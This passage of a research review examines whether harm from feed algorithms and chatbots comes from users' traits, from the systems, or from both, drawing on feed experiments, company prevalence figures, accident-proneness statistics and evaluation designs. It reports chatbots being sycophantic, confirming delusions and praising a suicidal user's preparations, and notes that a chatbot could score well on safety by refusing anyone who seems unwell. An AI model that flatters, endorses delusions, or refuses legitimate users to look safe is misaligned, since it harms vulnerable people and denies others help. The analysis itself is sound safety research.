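If users watch more of a topic than expected, the recommender has amplified it. On average, they watched less of the extreme topics than expected. Most users passed over the extreme videos, which made the recommender less likely to suggest them. The same software can therefore lead a random clicker towards extreme videos while leading real viewers away from them.

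Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the two findings can be compatible, but not that YouTube works this way, and they tried only one set of parameters. The model also keeps each user's tastes fixed however much they watch, which is a more serious limit for the present question because it rules out radicalisation by assumption. The model can explain how fixed tastes and a recommender produce a viewing history, but not where those tastes came from.

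### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feed on X, formerly Twitter, can change people. In 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts they do not follow, and a chronological feed of the accounts they do follow. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment turned the algorithm on for some users, turned it off for others, and left the rest on the feed they already used.

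The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
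| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A lack of participants does not explain the second result, because about three times as many people started with the algorithm as without it. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or on affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party than the other one.

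Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises partly from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. After the seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had not. Switching the algorithm off would not remove those posts, because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows.

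The evidence for this explanation has a gap, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later switched it off. One group switched it on and a different group switched it off, and those who switched it on had earlier actively chosen to avoid it. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, might affect both a person's choice of feed and their response to it. A better test would give chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away from a random half, and then compare the two halves.

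Even so, the first half of the experiment shows how a system can create what later looks like a trait of the user. Someone who studied these people after the seven weeks would find that some followed conservative activists and reasonably record a preference for such content. The preference might be sincere, but random assignment shows that the algorithm helped to produce it. The subscriptions in Chen and colleagues' data and the partisan histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots copied could have the same origin. Treating everything a person chooses today as their own contribution leaves out any earlier influence the system had on them.

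Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats. The sample was too small to establish this firmly, but it fits the view that predisposition and exposure combine to change opinions.

### The null results from Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on feeds had suggested otherwise. During the 2020 American election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of these users a chronological feed for three months. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on Facebook this raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half.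 Yet polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some users saw less content from people and pages that shared their politics. Among 23,377 participants, such content made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw. The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight measures of attitudes.

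These results are evidence against the idea that a feed continuously maintains people's opinions, so that changing it would quickly change their minds. They do not rule out that the feed helped form those opinions, because both experiments took something away from people who had already used it. The same is true of the half of the X experiment that also found no effect. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal documents, raised a similar objection (Stars and Stripes, 2023). She argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups whose posts would fill a chronological feed too.

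The two results are also closer than they look. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude. Switching on X's algorithm moved the combined measure of political opinions by 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The Facebook study could therefore have missed an effect slightly smaller than X's. The studies also measured different outcomes, and neither found a change in affective polarisation, which both measured.

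Affective polarisation can change when researchers target it more directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, which changed how participants felt about the other party. By contrast, switching an entire algorithm on or off changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

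The algorithmic feed in the Meta experiments was also changing. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce misinformation. It also reports that, in a separate dataset, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse because Meta had temporarily improved the algorithmic one. This criticism mainly affects the finding about untrustworthy content. It does not explain why attitudes stayed the same, but it does mean the results may not apply to Facebook's usual algorithm.

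Experiments on individual users cannot measure all of an algorithm's effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking posts by engagement may also change what people write. Moving one person to a chronological feed does not undo this, because the people they follow are still writing for audiences whose feeds are ranked by engagement.

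### Different users, different feeds

Average effects can also hide large differences between users. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the November 2024 election. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled each account, playing one of 14 personas with a set age, home and political outlook. The model read every post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account used both the algorithmic and the chronological feed, and the researchers compared the posts in the two feeds.

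Across all accounts, toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed, but the increase was 80% for left-leaning personas and there was no significant change for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts were more common in the algorithmic feed for both groups, by 22% and 25%. Left-leaning posts were 17% less common in the algorithmic feed for right-leaning personas and about equally common in both feeds for left-leaning ones.

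These percentages compare an account's algorithmic feed with its own chronological feed, so they depend on whom the persona follows. Suppose that 5.4% of posts in everyone's algorithmic feed are toxic. If 3% of posts from the accounts that left-leaning personas follow are toxic, the algorithm raises their exposure by 80%. If the figure for right-leaning personas is 5.6%, the algorithm lowers their exposure by about 4%. The whole difference would then come from the accounts they follow, because the algorithm shows everyone the same share of toxic posts. The percentages alone are not enough to tell this case from one in which the algorithm selects more toxic posts for left-leaning users.

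Another part of the study deals with this problem by keeping the persona the same and changing only the age, gender or location that X could see or infer. On average these changes had little effect. But within individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance, and they went in both directions. An audit that pooled the personas would have missed them. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory. All the accounts were new, and GPT-4o may not react to posts as people do.

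### From feeds to chatbots

The research on feeds suggests some caution about simulated chatbot users. The ones in the previous section tried to draw out unsafe replies, much as a sock puppet clicks on every recommendation. To learn how much real users' choices matter, researchers could use Brown and colleagues' design, letting some participants write whatever they like to a chatbot, giving others a fixed set of messages, and seeing which problems appear in both groups.

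If a chatbot's replies encourage a delusion, the user's later request to confirm it is partly a result of those replies, as the feedback loop between chatbot and user would predict. The request can still look like evidence of what the user brought to the conversation. A company that moved its long-standing users to a more careful model and saw no improvement might conclude that the old model had done no harm. That could be as mistaken as inferring from the switch-off results that X's algorithm has no influence. Randomly assigning new users to the two models would be a fairer test.

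The reassuring findings about YouTube are harder to apply to chatbots. A recommender can only select existing videos, and it relies on the habits of similar viewers. When hardly anyone shares a belief, there are few videos about it and few similar viewers, which limits how much recommendations can reinforce it. A chatbot doesn't have this limit because it writes its replies for one person. For the woman whose doctors published her case, ChatGPT could immediately write about her dead brother using details she supplied, even though no video about him existed.

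Recommenders also tend to steer people back towards popular content, and after a change in viewing, YouTube's suggestions adjusted within about 30 videos. A flattering chatbot has less of this moderating effect because its replies adapt to the individual user and the whole conversation so far. But a chatbot can also tell a user directly that a belief is false and explain why, whereas a recommender can only suggest another video.

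The outcomes differ too, since the feed experiments mostly measured political opinions. The X experiment also measured life satisfaction and found no effect, but none of these studies was designed to detect psychosis or suicide.

Counterfactual bots would be difficult to use with chatbots. A bot can watch the same 60 videos as a real person because a video is the same for every viewer. But it cannot replay a person's messages to a different chatbot in the same way, because each message responds to a reply the second chatbot may never have given. Researchers could replay a real conversation up to a chosen point and compare how several chatbots answer the next message. To learn what the person would have written after that, they would need a simulated user or a new experiment with real people.

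## What it shows that few users are harmed

In Chen and colleagues' YouTube data, very few viewers accounted for most of the time spent on extremist channels. Worrying conversations with chatbots also seem to be rare and concentrated. Harm can be concentrated by chance or for other reasons, so this pattern doesn't prove that the few users involved have a lasting trait that the others lack, though people often treat it as proof.

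### What the companies counted

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 but gave no new percentages. If the 2025 percentages still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

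These figures describe the users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on it. The 0.07% could be the same whether ChatGPT calmed all of these people or made them all worse. In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That could prevent a lot of harm without changing how many users arrive in distress.

It is also unclear from a weekly figure whether the same people show signs every week. If they do, the share over a year is still 0.07%, which would suggest a lasting trait. If different people do each week, the share is 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%, which would suggest a temporary state.

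Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more closely at the chatbot's side. They used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048% there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

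About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort, and the more often that potential was realised. This pattern may not reflect a stable trait of the user, because Sharma and colleagues defined vulnerability by distressing circumstances, including isolation and major life changes, and many of those are temporary. The same model also rated the user's vulnerability and Claude's replies from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have raised both ratings. The signs of realised distortion were most strongly associated with two other factors, treating Claude as an authority and being attached to it, which can both develop during the conversations.

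Neither company measured harm caused by its chatbot. Sharma and colleagues came closer, but they could not know what a user would have believed without Claude, and they missed people who never came back to describe what happened. Their overall rates are also low partly because about 40% of conversations concerned software development. Fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

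*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) gives a later figure, based on a search of the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The search found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, 17 of them in their first psychotic episode. This figure is hardly comparable with OpenAI's, which is a share of all users in a week, because it is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and depends on what staff wrote down. Bergson and colleagues nevertheless think the two figures agree.

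The 28 patients did not differ significantly in past hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts from 17 other patients with psychosis whose chatbot use seemed harmless. This is weak evidence against the idea that a psychiatric history identifies the people at risk, because a comparison this small could miss a large difference.

Milder experiences are much more common. Among the young Americans who scored high for psychosis risk in Buck and Maheux's survey, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences involving AI. Whether "few" users are affected depends a good deal on how severe an experience must be to count.

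### How chance concentrates harm

Suppose that 10,000 people all run exactly the same risk, and that they suffer an average of 0.1 events each over some period. If the events are independent, the share of people who suffer *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

share with *k* events = e^(−0.1) × 0.1^*k* / *k*!

Greenwood and Yule's *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920) works out this case. On average, 9,048 people have no events, 905 have one, 45 have two and 2 have three. About 9.5% of people suffer all of the events, and 47 people, fewer than one in 200, suffer nearly a tenth of them. A researcher who interviewed those 47 would probably find something unusual in their pasts, as one would with any 47 people, but it would have nothing to do with the events.

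Events look concentrated in fewer people when the period is shorter. Haight (2001), in *Accident Proneness*, repeats a 1956 example from R. L. Moore. Britain had about 6 million licensed drivers in 1952, and about 200,000 vehicles were in accidents that caused injuries, so roughly 3% of drivers at most had 100% of the accidents. In an average hour only 25 drivers had one, so 0.0004% of drivers had 100% of that hour's accidents. Haight calls inferring a trait from such numbers the "Great Percentage Fallacy". It is easy to make the same mistake with the share of users harmed in a single week, or the share of single conversations that involve harm.

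### Accident proneness

In 1919, Greenwood and Woods reported on accidents among about 650 women who made six-inch shells in British munitions factories during the First World War. Over five weeks, 26 of the women had three or more accidents. If all the women had been equally at risk, we would expect only eight to have had that many. This is better evidence than a percentage alone, because it compares the concentration of accidents with what chance would produce.

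Greenwood and Yule proposed that each woman had her own constant accident rate. A few years later, this rate became known as "accident proneness", and psychologists tried to measure it by testing reaction time, coordination, steadiness and much else. According to Haight, they searched for some thirty years and published hundreds of papers, but found no test that correlated strongly with people's accidents. The idea became popular anyway. In 1938, a report to the US Congress described a small group of drivers who were "definitely accident prone". The idea appealed to public agencies because taking away a few licences would be cheaper than making all cars and roads safer.

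Statisticians discredited the idea of accident proneness after the Second World War. Arbous and Kerrich wrote in 1951 that "accident-prone Percy" was a figment of the imagination. Rorotoko's *Accident Prone* (2009) describes how factories meanwhile installed guards and changed their equipment, which made it hard to press the wrong control or put a hand in the wrong place. In the 1960s, safety campaigners argued that car designers should expect crashes and protect the people inside.

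Haight still guesses that some people are more prone to accidents, and thinks they may compensate by taking more care. Psychiatrists also have an advantage over the accident researchers, because an assessment made in advance does predict psychosis to some extent. The failure of the accident proneness theory is therefore a reason to demand a measurement of lasting vulnerability to chatbots before believing in it, but is no evidence against it.

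### Two explanations for the same counts

When harm is more concentrated than chance would explain, fixed differences between people are one possible explanation. Another is that everyone starts with the same risk, but each harmful event makes that person's next one more likely. For example, a woman who has burnt her fingers may handle the next shell clumsily. Statisticians call this contagion, although nothing passes from one person to another.

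The table compares three explanations with the accidents of the women who made shells.

| Accidents in five weeks | Women observed | Equal, constant risk | Fixed differences in risk | Equal start, each accident raises risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

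The fourth column is Greenwood and Yule's own. They assumed that each woman's rate was constant but that rates varied between women along a skewed curve, with most low and a few high. About one woman in twenty would then have had more than three times the average rate.

For the last column, every woman starts with the same rate of about 0.38 accidents per five weeks. Her rate doubles after her first accident, reaches three times its starting level after her second, and so on. Even without any initial differences between the women, the predictions are the same to within one woman in every row.

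The match is no coincidence. In both cases, the share of women with *k* accidents is very nearly

*p* × (1 − *p*)^*k*, with *p* ≈ 0.68.

With fixed differences, *p* is 1 / (1 + 0.46), where 0.46 is the average number of accidents per woman. With contagion, it is e^(−0.38), the chance of having no accident in five weeks at the starting rate. Both come to about 0.68. The formula is a simple case of the negative binomial distribution, and J. O. Irwin proved in 1941 that contagion, like fixed differences, can produce that distribution. A table of totals therefore cannot show which hypothesis is correct, however many people it covers, although MacKenzie (1985) calls the two "ostensibly separate" in *Covariate Models for Accident Data*.

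Greenwood and Yule expected both fixed differences between people and the effects of earlier accidents to influence accident risk. They could fit the model with fixed differences "with great ease", but the general model, in which accidents change later risk, required very heavy arithmetic. This may have helped the idea of a fixed trait spread.

Suppose OpenAI found that a small group of users had most of the conversations that showed signs of delusion. Those users might have been vulnerable all along. Or an early conversation might have made more such conversations likely by leaving each of them with a belief to return to, or with fewer friends to argue against it.

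The few users who are harmed might also just use ChatGPT more. Someone who has twenty times as many conversations as the average user would have about twenty times as many harmful ones, even if every conversation carried the same risk for everybody. The software described in *GWRM* divides the variation in such counts into chance, differences in exposure, and differences between individuals.

### Data that could separate them

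Accident dates are more informative than totals. If each woman's accident rate were fixed, the women would average about 0.46 accidents in the next five weeks, the same as in the first five. If each accident raised a woman's risk, they would average about 0.68, because more of them would have a raised risk by then.

In practice, risk changes for other reasons too, such as experience or a new machine. If everyone's risk fell steadily while they had no accidents and jumped after each one, in the right proportions, the dated records would look exactly as they would with fixed differences between people, so the dates couldn't distinguish the two explanations at all.

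Researchers can better distinguish the two explanations by following people for years and modelling both at once. *Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events* reports such an analysis of more than 46,000 people in two national surveys, each of which follows the same households with yearly interviews. The model gives each person and each household its own baseline rate of adverse events, then estimates how strongly last year's number of events predicts this year's.

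If the risk is a trait, it should follow a person into a different situation. In a study published in 1952, A. M. Adelstein examined accidents among men who coupled and moved railway wagons in South Africa. The men with the most accidents in their first year did not have significantly more than the others over the next three. Accidents at work were also not associated with accidents at home. The group that Adelstein could follow for eleven years showed stronger evidence of lasting differences, but chance still mattered more.

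For chatbots, researchers would have to follow users from their first conversation. They could then see whether worrying conversations occur at a steady rate per hour of use or become more frequent after the first worrying one, and whether the rate stays the same when a user switches to another system. Sharma and colleagues could not check either, because they analysed each conversation in isolation.

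An experiment would be more convincing. When a user first shows signs of a delusion, the company could choose at random between two acceptable ways of replying, one of which challenges the belief more directly. If the users in one group then had fewer such conversations over the following months, the first conversation must have affected the later ones. A null result would be less informative, because the two replies might be equally good.

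### The prevention paradox

Even if researchers did all this and found a trait that greatly raises the risk, most of the harm could still happen to people without it. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1985 that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk.

In a hypothetical population of a million users, 2% each have a 1% chance of being harmed by a chatbot, and the rest have a 0.05% chance.

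| | Users | Risk | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Low risk | 980,000 | 0.05% | 490 |

A high-risk user is 20 times as likely to be harmed as anyone else, but 71% of cases occur in the low-risk group. A programme that identified all 20,000 high-risk users and protected them perfectly would prevent 200 cases. A change to the chatbot that cut everyone's risk by 30% would prevent 207 without requiring anyone to identify the high-risk users.

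Rose called it a paradox that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it. Here, the change to the chatbot lowers a low-risk user's chance of harm from 5 in 10,000 to 3.5 in 10,000. If the change also made the chatbot slightly less pleasant or useful, most users would have good reason to feel worse off.

The result depends on how large the difference in risk is. If the high-risk users had a 5% chance of harm, they would account for 1,000 cases and the other users for 490, and protecting the high-risk users would be the better plan. Nobody knows which of these examples is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured the risk of harm from chatbots in either group.

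### Finding the few

Protecting a small group of users requires identifying them. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. If 0.07% of users show these signs, as OpenAI estimates, a million users would divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 630 | 70 | 700 |
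| No signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |

Of the 10,623 people flagged, 630 have signs, so only about 6% of the detector's flags are correct. For half to be correct, it would have to avoid flagging about 99.94% of users without signs. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent, it would flag about 41% of users without signs at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists who write about paranoia.

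The same arithmetic makes the 0.07% uncertain. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1% even if nobody had any signs. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

A detector can be useful even if 94% of its flags are wrong. The people it flags are about 85 times as likely to have signs as the average user, and by watching 1.1% of users it reaches 90% of those with signs. There are about 16 false alarms for each correct flag, so acting on flags is worthwhile if the benefit of a correct one is more than 16 times the harm of a false one. If the only response is to move the conversation to a more cautious model, as OpenAI already does with some sensitive conversations, a false alarm does the user very little harm. Mistakenly alerting a friend or relative does more, and closing the account of someone who relies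 on it could be harmful even when the flag is right. Safeguards for a group that is easier to identify, such as age checks for minors, involve a different trade-off.

Companies could also act on a user's record without deciding what explains it, as driver point systems do. According to Rorotoko, Connecticut introduced one in the 1930s that took drivers off the road after enough errors, and the practice outlived the theory of accident proneness. But a bad record usually overstates future risk. The 26 women with three or more accidents had 28% of all the accidents in those five weeks. The models in the table predict that they would have only about 12% of the accidents in the next five weeks, whether their risk was fixed or their earlier accidents had raised it.

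## How each view changes the testing of AI systems

A company has to test its chatbot even if it can't reliably identify its vulnerable users. Whom it tests the chatbot on and what it counts as a failure depend on where it thinks the harm comes from.

| | If harm comes from a trait of the user | If harm comes from the system | If harm comes from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the chatbot recognise fragile users and answer them safely? | How does the chatbot behave with everyone? | Which users fare badly with which systems? |
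| Unit scored | A single reply | Many replies, or whole conversations | Whole conversations, or months of use |
| Sample | People who show signs of illness | Users in general | Several kinds of user, including healthy ones, each with several systems |
| Measure | Share of replies that clinicians consider safe | Rate of a behaviour such as sycophancy | Gap between systems for each kind of user |
| Harm missed | Harm to people who show no signs, or who become vulnerable during the conversation | Severe harm to a small group, which the average hides | Harm to kinds of user whom nobody thought to include |

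### Testing replies to fragile users

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a test that suits the trait view. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for a safe reply to a user with signs of psychosis, and human raters used them to produce an agreed set of ratings. The researchers then checked whether language models, alone or as a panel, could reproduce those ratings. A test like this is easy to repeat, and a chatbot that fails it is clearly unsafe. Passing is weaker evidence of safety, because real users often give fewer signs that something is wrong.

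The same advice can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge misses without knowing who is asking. They asked three chatbots general questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium or high vulnerability, where "high" meant several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the model saw the profile. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed about the same or rose by a point.

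To test whether chatbots give safer answers when users say more about themselves, the researchers added up to five facts from the profile to each question. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without the profile. The facts that professionals thought most relevant worked no better than those that users said they would mention, because both groups mostly named the same facts.

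The size of this gap depends on the judge. No experts checked the ratings, and a model may mark advice down simply because the user is described as poor, ill and alone. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates real health conversations with and without the user's profile, and its scoring rule adds to this problem. The judge can add a point for users with strong resources and subtract one for highly vulnerable users, so the rule alone could separate the two groups by two points. Researchers could test a judge for this bias by including answers that suit vulnerable users especially well and checking whether it marks those down too.

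A chatbot could also score well on safety by refusing to talk to anyone who seems unwell. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), which presents an early benchmark of safety for particular users, therefore measures helpfulness as well.

### What an average hides

On the system view, testers should first measure the chatbot's default behaviour, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did when they counted undue agreement in 14 models. Default rates would also provide a baseline for the logs of harmed users, in which Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often chatbots are usually sycophantic.

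In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) criticise most current tests for scoring single replies, treating all users as alike, and measuring what a model writes instead of how it affects people. For example, a sycophancy rate based on single replies doesn't show whether anyone believed the flattery, and it averages over users whom the same reply may affect very differently.

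Suppose testers score harm on a scale where lower is better. System A scores 2 with robust users and 6 with vulnerable ones, while system B scores 3 and 4.

| Share of users who are vulnerable | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.04 | 3.01 |
| One third | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Half | 4 | 3.5 |

If a share *v* of users is vulnerable, A averages 2 + 4*v* and B averages 3 + *v*. A has the better average until a third of users are vulnerable, after which B does. Neither system's behavior changes between rows, so the choice of test sample determines which one scores better.

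The result also depends on whether testers average over users or conversations. If vulnerable people are 1% of users but each has 50 times as many conversations as any other user, they account for about a third of all conversations. A then wins easily on the average per user but only ties on the average per conversation.

Even if the true share is 1%, A may not be the better choice. If the scores count cases of harm, A causes fewer. But if they are ratings, averaging them counts every step on the scale as equally bad. Moving from 2 to 3 might mean a little more flattery, while moving from 4 to 6 might mean endorsing a delusion. A company should therefore publish each group's scores separately and state the mix of users behind any average.

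### Crossing users with systems

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases of harm, three each involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The study varied the person's age, gender and income to get 24 combinations per case. A language model wrote five scenarios for each combination in each case, 2,160 in all. It also wrote the user's messages, following clinical accounts of how each condition gets worse. Four chatbots answered these messages, producing 157,054 turns. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply after the opening messages made further harm more or less likely, and rated 37% as making it more likely.

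On average across the six conditions, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model its developer had adapted for role-play. Results also varied by condition, and when neutral replies are excluded, 76.7% of replies helped for depression but only 45.3% for addiction and for homicide. Age, gender and income had smaller effects. The odds of a helpful reply were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults, roughly a drop from 59 helpful replies in 100 to 52.

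The researchers attribute 96.1% of the variation to "system-level" factors and 3.1% to demographics. However, they counted the type of harm and the stage of the crisis as system-level, and both describe the user. The 96.1% figure therefore can't show how much the choice of chatbot mattered compared with the user's condition, which limits its support for the system view.

Averages are misleading here too. The paper reports that three of the four chatbots did much worse at stage 5, the most extreme stage, and concludes that they break down when a crisis becomes severe. But only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage, and the chatbots handled homicide badly in general. Google's Gemma 3 helped in 51.1% of its stage 5 replies, compared with 37.8% of its homicide replies overall.

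The chatbots often missed indirect signs of danger. In one scenario, a user at risk of suicide described setting up automatic bill payments and putting the house papers in a folder for a niece. Gemma praised this as practical and responsible, and a judge who saw only that exchange might have agreed. GPT-5-mini, which judged the replies, also had a description of the scenario and its expected outcome. This helped it recognise the danger, but knowing the expected outcome may also have made it judge the replies more harshly.

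The user's messages were written in advance, so every chatbot received the same ones and the comparison is fair. But the simulated user gets worse whatever the chatbot says, so the test covers only the user's effect on the chatbot and not the chatbot's effect on the user. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which used 30 personas drawn from 40 real cases, the simulated users reacted to the chatbot's replies. Their conversations with different systems therefore diverged, which makes the systems harder to compare. Researchers need both kinds of test. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still show the behaviours typical of such spirals.

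*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a test of each persona in a suicidal crisis on each of several platforms. Conversations with at least five warning signs counted as high-intensity harm. With companion apps, which offer a character to befriend, 30% to 100% of conversations reached that level, depending on the persona and the app. With general chatbots, the persona seemed to matter more. An elderly widow's conversations averaged 6.8 warning signs, compared with 2.5 for a young man at the same stage of crisis.

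The paper concludes that harm from companion apps hardly depends on the persona. This would fit the system view, but each combination had only ten trials. A result of three in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the test could have missed large differences between personas.

### Following real users for weeks

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied about 47,000 turns of real conversations with GPT-4.1 and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. They used a language model to label what the user disclosed in each turn and how the chatbot responded. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to answer a given kind of disclosure with responses such as advice, a question or agreement.

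GPT-4.1 held weekly conversations with 110 people for four weeks. The chance that it asked a follow-up question when they expressed inner distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The chatbot increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere, but it rarely challenged them more. The mix of things users disclosed did not detectably change over the month, so a change in subject does not explain the drift.

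A test of single replies would miss this, because a referral in the fourth week can look safe. It is less clear that the drift is harmful, because Chu and colleagues did not relate it to how users fared, and a referral may sometimes be better than another question. They also found hints that the pairing of user and system matters. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness when an outside event had upset them, and Replika asked such people more questions when the distress came from within. The groups were small, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

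A company that ranks users by how many of their messages are flagged as alarming can end up watching healthy users more closely than vulnerable ones. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults used a role-play platform modelled on Character.AI for a week and then stopped for a week. Questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety divided them into a healthy group of 57 and three vulnerable groups of 10 to 23 people. Moderation software flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges, mostly for violence or harassment, but only 6% to 11% of the vulnerable groups' exchanges. Some of the flagged exchanges were obviously play, such as a fantasy fight alongside an anime villain.

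Depression scores fell during the week of use in two of the vulnerable groups. Deng and colleagues report that in one of those groups, which had ten people, scores rose again after they stopped using the platform. If that is right, a study that ended on day seven would have recorded only a benefit. But the evidence is poor. The published test statistic of 1.05 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040. The earlier fall is also doubtful, because people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

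### A design that could separate the three views

A sound test would combine simulated conversations with studies of real people, in six steps.

1. Cross user profiles with systems. Each profile should specify lasting traits and temporary states separately, so that the same anxious person appears both rested and after two nights without sleep. Four traits, two states and five systems make 40 combinations.
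2. Add healthy controls who make the same requests. A rested and a sleepless control with each system bring the total to 50 combinations.
3. Repeat every conversation. In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the reliability of a score rose from 0.75 for one run to 0.9 for the average of three. Ten runs of each combination would take 500 conversations, fewer than their 810.
4. Change one message. At a turn chosen in advance, replace the chatbot's reply in a random half of the runs with one that gently questions the user's belief, and let the conversations continue. Any later difference beyond chance is then an effect of that reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues intervened only after a bad reply, so their results do not cover ordinary ones.
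5. Check the scores against people. Randomly assign volunteers to some of the same systems and measure their beliefs, mood, sleep and dependence over several months.
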